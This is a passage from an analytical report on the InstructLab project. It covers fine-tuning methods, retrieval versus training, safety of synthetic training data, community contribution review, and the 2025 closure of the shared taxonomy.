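*G*′ = *G* − *UU*ᵀ*GVV*ᵀ,

where *U* and *V* contain the protected output and input patterns. This removes changes that link a protected input to a protected output. It leaves in place changes that link a protected input to an unprotected output, or the reverse, and Chavan and colleagues argue that these also disturb old abilities. Besides, the optimiser rescales the gradient after the filter has acted on it. In a small experiment with a stricter filter, they found that 69% of the final change still affected protected patterns.

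The change of view is fairly plain in Red Hat's current software. Training Hub, its library of tuning methods, uses InstructLab's training code for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a separate program for OSFT (Red Hat, 2025). Red Hat now warns that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy a model's existing skills and says that adjusting the learning rate won't fix the problem. In 2024, the LAB team had presented careful training settings, together with replay, as a way to avoid this loss.

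### Training on documents or looking them up

Red Hat has said that InstructLab and retrieval (RAG) "solve different problems". That is true of skills, since retrieving a passage from a manual won't do much to improve a model's prose. For factual knowledge, such as a company's expense policy, the two methods overlap, and the choice should depend on accuracy and cost.

Murdock, in *[ilab] Investigate ilab-trained Granite + RAG vs off-the-shelf models*, describes Red Hat's plan to compare a Granite model that had both InstructLab training and retrieval with off-the-shelf Llama and Mistral models. One comparison would give those models retrieval too, and the other would not. The internal work item is marked as done but does not include the results.

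Even good results from this design would leave the main question open. If trained Granite with retrieval beat Llama without it, retrieval alone might explain the difference. Giving every model retrieval makes the effect of training easier to see, but Granite and Llama also differ in other ways. The most useful test would compare four versions of a single model: untouched, with training only, with retrieval only, and with both.

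Training alone may not be dependable. FineTuneBench, a test of commercial fine-tuning services, checked whether models could answer reworded questions about facts they had been trained on. Average accuracy was 37% for new facts and 19% for updates to old ones, according to *RAG vs Fine-Tuning*, a summary by the consultancy Zartis. LAB might do better, because it trains the student on many different questions about each document. But even with better training data, retrieval would still have a practical advantage, because when the expense policy changes, the company can replace the document instead of retraining the model.

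### Safe data and safe behaviour

The LAB researchers tried to keep harmful material out of the training data by putting rules against it in the prompts they gave Mixtral for writing, filtering and grading examples. Red Hat says in its explainer that this automated checking ensures the example answers are "grounded and safe".

Harmless training data does not by itself make a safe model. A chatbot usually learns to refuse a harmful request, such as one for a phishing email, from examples of similar requests being refused. LAB's filter is meant to remove harmful questions, so it would probably remove many of these examples too. A model trained almost entirely on helpful answers to harmless requests may learn to help with any request. The base model also retains what it learned in pre-training, including harmful material.

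When InstructLab's developers released a community version of Granite, they wrote in the *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* that the model "has not undergone any safety alignment" and might produce problematic outputs. They warned that without safeguards and RLHF, people could use it to create disinformation or other harmful content. They also wrote that the teacher model had checked the questions and answers for safety, but that check concerned the data, while the warning concerned how the model might behave.

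None of the six benchmarks in the LAB paper measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Pareja and colleagues did include ToxiGen, a benchmark based on machine-written hate speech, but only when they compared batch sizes on the TULU data. The scores, 0.54 and 0.55, therefore don't measure the effect of LAB's own data.

A company that starts with a safety-trained model also risks undoing that training when it tunes the model. Red Hat lists this among the dangers of ordinary fine-tuning, but Nayak and colleagues found more mixed results. They compared the safety of Llama 2 7B Chat's responses before and after it learned the eight tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model made 2% of responses less safe and left the rest about the same, while OSFT made 4% less safe and 18% safer.

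Replay made 12% of responses worse, which is a concern for LAB. Replay can only help a model retain what the buffer contains, and here the buffer held examples from the earlier tasks rather than from Meta's safety training. LAB's buffer likewise holds data from its earlier phases, so it would give the model no practice in refusing harmful requests unless a developer added examples of safe behaviour.

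## Did the community improve the model, and what became of the project?

There is little evidence that the community improved the model. InstructLab published one model that it called a community build, in December 2024. It does not seem to have published a count of the public contributions in that model, and the model card has no benchmark scores. Nine months later the project closed its taxonomy to contributions and continued as software for tuning models.

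### From pull request to model

One skill accepted into the taxonomy teaches a model to list synonyms. Its qna.yaml file pairs six questions, such as "List three synonyms for the word attend and separate with newline", with answers. A second file gives the source, the author and the licence. A contributor submitted the two files as a pull request.

InstructLab asked contributors to provide evidence in the form that came with each pull request: a sample prompt, the original model's response and the response after they had tuned the model on their own computer. They had to confirm that they had generated synthetic data from their examples without errors and had left out confidential information. They also signed the Developer Certificate of Origin, a standard open-source declaration that they had the right to submit the work.

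Next, one program checked the file's format, and another scanned it for personal information, hate speech, profanity and sexual content. The scan did not cover the source documents for factual contributions, though the maintainers planned to add them.

Reviewers from Red Hat and IBM then examined the submission, according to InstructLab's community guide. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* describes how they divided the work. Volunteers or staff called triagers checked that the examples were complete, judged whether they could improve the model and made sure the skill was in the right part of the tree. Triagers could not merge a skill themselves, so they passed it to a separate team of approvers, who also had to see anything related to safety. If a triager was unsure, the team discussed the submission at a public meeting.

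InstructLab's *Docs* describe one more check. The project ran the data-generation software on the new examples and sent the contribution back if this failed. Otherwise, the contribution would go into the next model update.

Contributing facts took more work. Contributors had to convert the source document to Markdown, a simple text format, put it in their own Git repository, and enter the identifier of the exact version in the qna.yaml file. The project had instructions for submitting through GitHub's website, so people didn't have to use the command line. Even so, this was a lot to ask of the non-technical experts Red Hat had invited to take part.

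### What reviewers turned down

InstructLab's maintainers told triagers in their guide to reject answers that a chatbot had obviously written. Triagers who didn't know the style were to play with ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, until they could recognise it. The maintainers didn't explain the rule there, but the terms of use of proprietary models would be an obvious reason.

Reviewers also rejected a skill if they couldn't verify that the model lacked it. They turned down submissions with repetitive examples, missing answers, or answers that gave a result without the reasoning. Some people submitted facts as skills. The guide's example is advice on an uncommon error message in IBM Storage Fusion, a data-storage product.

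The project did not let the public contribute to core skills, which included mathematics and coding. It also stopped accepting jokes and poems after receiving a great many of them. In a stock reply to contributors, the maintainers explained that people disagree about what is funny and that puns require a native speaker's feel for English. They worried that by choosing among the submissions they were "possibly unconsciously biasing our model".

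These rules limited contributors to fairly narrow skills and, at first, up to 50 pieces of knowledge from Wikipedia. Developers almost always include Wikipedia in pre-training data, so most articles would have contained little that was new to the model. Recent events were an exception, and the taxonomy guide sensibly used the 2024 Oscars as its example.

IBM's own examples did not always meet the standard that reviewers set for the public. In the set on ordering events in time, one answer begins "Hello! I'm here to help you understand the order of arrival", which sounds very much like a chatbot. The set on reading tables has outright mistakes. One question gives the fruit that three people bought on each of three days and asks which day had the lowest total. The totals are

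5 + 3 + 2 = 10, 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 and 4 + 7 + 6 = 17,

so the answer is the first day, but IBM's answer is the third. Another answer names the wrong best-selling product for a region, although the question itself gives the right one.

A wrong seed matters more than an ordinary wrong training example because the teacher model generates many other examples modeled on it. It is unclear whether these seeds affected any released model, since the original LAB models learned their foundational skills from public datasets.

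### How many contributions got in?

A copy of the taxonomy from December 2025, three months after it closed, contains only 16 leaf nodes. Eleven are foundational skills, almost all credited to IBM. The other five are the synonyms skill, one for rewriting difficult text in plain language, one for replacing computing terms such as "blacklist", and two sets of facts from Wikipedia, on Taylor Swift's fans and the black-capped chickadee. The plain-language skill is credited to a username ending in "ibm", so some of these five may also have come from inside the company.

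This count leaves out entries that the project accepted but no longer had by December 2025. In an earlier taxonomy guide, InstructLab quoted examples from a table-reading skill and said they came from the actual file, but the December 2025 copy of the taxonomy doesn't include that skill.

Other figures don't show how many taxonomy pull requests the project merged. The script in Asghar's *taxonomy tracking* (2024) followed pull requests in the taxonomy's first weeks, but it counted open and rejected ones, not merged ones. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / instructlab / instructlab issue stats* lists 1,002 merged pull requests over the project's whole life, but these were changes to InstructLab's software.

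The taxonomy also had about 1,300 forks, or copies made by other GitHub users. People forked it to submit contributions, but the guide also suggested doing so to train a private model, and many forks may have led to neither.

### One community build

The maintainers had said they intended to retrain the shared model at least weekly. The community guide also told contributors that Merlinite "builds regularly" and that an update would follow some time after a merge.

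The published models do not show that the community improved the model. InstructLab's Hugging Face page lists seven entries, three of which are compressed copies of others on the list. The original Merlinite last changed on 19 April 2024, 18 days before the public launch, so it cannot contain later public contributions. The file history of InstructLab's *merlinite-7b-lab* shows only one upload of the weights.

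It is less clear whether granite-7b-lab, the Granite model that contributors could help improve, included any public contributions. InstructLab last updated it on 5 June 2024, a month after the launch, but that update could have changed only its description. A compressed copy dates from 24 April, so at least one version of the model predates the launch. It is equally unclear whether a variant of Merlinite that followed in late June included any public contributions.

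Other builds may have appeared on IBM's commercial platform, watsonx.ai. In a developer article, IBM wrote that the platform "regularly pulls in model updates from InstructLab". In its product documentation, IBM named granite-7b-lab and a larger multilingual model as supporting community contributions, and said customers could browse a tree of the skills contributed to a model. That tree would be useful evidence, but either an IBM employee or an outsider could have contributed any skill on it.

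The first model clearly labelled as a community build appeared in December 2024, 32 weeks after the launch. The *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* describes it as the first in a "community-driven, openly-reproducible model series". Each model in the series was to have a public base model, public or community-generated data and an open, repeatable method. Earlier models may also have included public contributions, since those alone would not have met the series' conditions.

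InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* explains how the team made these builds. Someone chose pull requests, added them to the taxonomy on the build machine and marked them on GitHub. The team then downloaded a ready-made community dataset, generated new data from the taxonomy and trained the model in two phases. LAB's researchers published evidence against phased training in the same month.

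The machine had eight Nvidia A100 chips, and the team had received it by 3 December, about two weeks before the release. It is unclear what became of the plan to use IBM's Vela supercomputer for weekly updates.

The team wanted a score of about 7.1 on MT-Bench, the conversation test, before it would consider a model for release. It could also run special versions of MT-Bench and MMLU to test what a model had learned from particular parts of the taxonomy, and compare the results with an older model's. These versions are well suited to checking whether a contribution worked, but the model card includes no results from them.

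The model also trained on the ready-made dataset, so even a good score would not show that the public's contributions had helped. To measure their effect, the team would have needed to train a second model without the chosen pull requests and compare the two. The build included only a few small contributions, so any difference on a general benchmark would probably have been too small to detect, and tests on individual skills would have been more informative.

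InstructLab's Hugging Face page lists no later model. The project published one labelled community build in the 69 weeks between the launch and the announcement that ended the community effort. IBM may have retrained models more often without releasing them.

### Reception and the question of ownership

The early reception was mostly favorable, but much of it came from people with a stake in the project or repeated their claims. Computer Weekly reported the case Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, made in his keynote. Techzine, a trade publication, wrote that IBM was "doing a good job" of using Red Hat to bring its technology to a wider community. Neither view was based on evidence that contributions had improved a model.

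RedMonk questioned the project more closely, even though IBM and Red Hat were both its customers. Its analyst, Stephen O'Grady, saw promise but had doubts about licensing and employers' consent. Companies had taken years to learn to use open-source software at scale, and he thought they might take similarly long to learn to use models with many contributors.

InstructLab's safeguards were the attribution file, the contributor's signed declaration and a "legal-hold" label for submissions that needed a lawyer's advice. The declaration relies mostly on contributors to check that they have the right to submit their material. For example, an employee who writes questions about insurance claims has to know whether the employer owns them, and a reviewer cannot easily check.

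The synonyms skill shows how easily a licensing problem could be missed. Its attribution file lists a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, although IBM (2024) had said it planned to use the community's contributions to improve what it offered clients. The contributor wrote the examples and could have granted wider rights, so this may have been a harmless mistake. But the process was supposed to include a licence check, and the skill was still in the taxonomy when the taxonomy closed.

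### A tool for private models

Companies could use InstructLab privately from the beginning. According to the taxonomy guide, they could copy the tree, add internal skills and train their own models, though they might need a lot of computing power. RHEL AI turned this into a supported product.

Red Hat promoted both uses. In slides for a 2024 event in Copenhagen, Red Hat (2024) described how pull requests would feed into a shared model that the project would release "periodically". It also suggested teaching a model a company's customer-service guidelines, business processes and way of reviewing code. A company would have little reason to send most of that to a public project. In 2025 IBM also offered InstructLab as a service on IBM Cloud.

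By then the public taxonomy was making the software harder for private users to use. In February 2025, Santamaria (2025) proposed a redesign, arguing that the project had built its file formats and folders around public submissions. Someone who only wanted to train a model on company documents had to follow the same rules. People struggled to decide where in a huge tree to put a file, although the software only needed to know whether it contained knowledge or a skill.

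Santamaria had read the data-generation code and found that it used the folder names only to spot new files and name temporary ones. But the maintainers had told contributors that the structure of the tree formed part of the prompt to the teacher model, and triagers were supposed to check folder names for that reason. LAB's main idea is to prompt the teacher with examples of one task at a time. That works with any set of separate files, even without a tree, so the finding doesn't undermine it.

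The proposal also criticized YAML, the text format for contributions. Red Hat (2024) had praised its "intuitive syntax" at the launch, but Santamaria called it "notoriously complex" and pointed out that it has at least nine ways to write text that runs over several lines. The automatic checker flagged long lines and stray spaces, which most people who write in a word processor would never notice. The taxonomy guide had already warned contributors that some software reads an unquoted "Yes" as the logical value "true".

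Santamaria suggested letting people write in an ordinary text editor and having software convert the result. The folders would become optional labels, and users could keep documents wherever they liked instead of in Git. Contributors would learn to write questions as if for a reading-comprehension exam.

Several reviewers liked the general direction but objected to parts of it. One said that without nested groups the result would not really be a taxonomy. This reviewer suggested that the groups might help a developer shrink an oversized dataset without losing whole subjects, or split it to train several specialist models, but conceded that a hypothetical use was not a great reason to keep them. Another reviewer pointed out that Git records who changed a document and when, which would matter to a company with two conflicting versions of its HR policy. Santamaria replied that most companies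 already had their own systems for this.

The proposal was marked "proposed", and RHEL AI 1.5 did not include the simpler system. Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files* tells customers to write qna.yaml files, keep their documents in a Git repository and enter the identifier of the right version, much as public contributors had done.

### The end of the shared taxonomy

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would move its main components into separate projects, so that each would be easier to maintain and could develop faster. The software would serve "primarily as a framework SDK for model tuning", meaning a set of parts that developers can build into their own programs.

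The announcement included thanks for people's contributions, including new knowledge submitted by pull request. It gave a general reason for the change, "evolving technical needs", and did not mention the number of contributions, the cost of training or the results of the community build. Any of these could have played a part, but the announcement does not support one explanation over another.

A week later, on 9 September, the maintainers archived the taxonomy, which made it read-only and ended new submissions. They also archived the main command-line tool and the original data-generation library. The *Taxonomy Schema*, the code that checked the format of contributions, closed on the same day. The training library stayed open.

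The announcement directed people to two successors from Red Hat's AI Innovation Team, SDG Hub for generating data and Training Hub for training models. Red Hat was still promoting OSFT, one of Training Hub's methods, in July 2026. A company can use these tools privately to do most of what InstructLab did, with a wider choice of models and methods. The announcement named no successor to the taxonomy or the community build, so it gave the public no new place to send examples for a shared model. InstructLab's Hugging Face page displayed the same announcement, but the text below it still invited pull requests to the taxonomy.
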